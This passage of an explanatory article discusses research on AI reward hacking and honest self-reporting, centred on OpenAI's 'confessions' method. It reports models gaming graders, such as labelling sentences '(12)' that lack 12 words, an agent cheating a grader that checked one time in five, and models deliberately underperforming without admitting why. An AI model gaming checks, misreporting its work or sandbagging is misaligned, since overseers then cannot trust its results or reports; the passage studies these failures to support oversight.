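The wording also matters. Of the outside sources that Seo and colleagues tried, "ChatGPT said the answer is X" improved accuracy least when X was right, and it did less damage than most when X was wrong. A user who wants an independent answer is better off leaving the first one out. Testing code thoroughly or reading the original source for a factual claim is better than either kind of second opinion, because the result doesn't depend on what any rater liked.

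### Rewarding an honest report separately

Developers can also change what a model gains by admitting a fault. In OpenAI's *confessions* method, the model completes a task, then reports whether it met each requirement. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the task. The agent discussed earlier, whose grader checked the work only one time in five, lost its reward if it admitted failure. Under OpenAI's method, it would keep that reward and earn another for the admission.

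*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why a model might report honestly on a task even if it cheated. Suppose a real attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick therefore gets more reward on average. Suppose a false denial in the report also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Honesty in the report then gets more reward on average if the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, which is likely because the model can point to the trick it used.

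The researchers tested this idea by asking a model to write sentences of exact lengths and using a weak model that counted badly as the judge. The first model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at catching failures in the task, but the accuracy of the reports rose to nearly 100%, even though the same weak model judged them. In later tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, training generally made models more likely to admit what they had done and to count it as a failure. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where models often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say they were trying to avoid a high score.

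This remedy addresses reward-seeking by making honesty the easier way to get reward, though the model's tendency to pursue reward remains. It should also weaken a trained habit of reporting success, since training now rewards a different kind of report. The argument is weaker when the model reports that nothing went wrong, because the judge must then check the whole answer to verify this. Barak and colleagues also found that models were more likely to miss failures caused by confusion than deliberate ones, so a confidently mistaken model may write a sincere report that is no more reliable than its answer.

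The method has not solved the problem of undisclosed suggestions either. In tests of whether a monitor could detect the influence of a hint or bias, one that read the confession often did worse than one that read the model's step-by-step reasoning.
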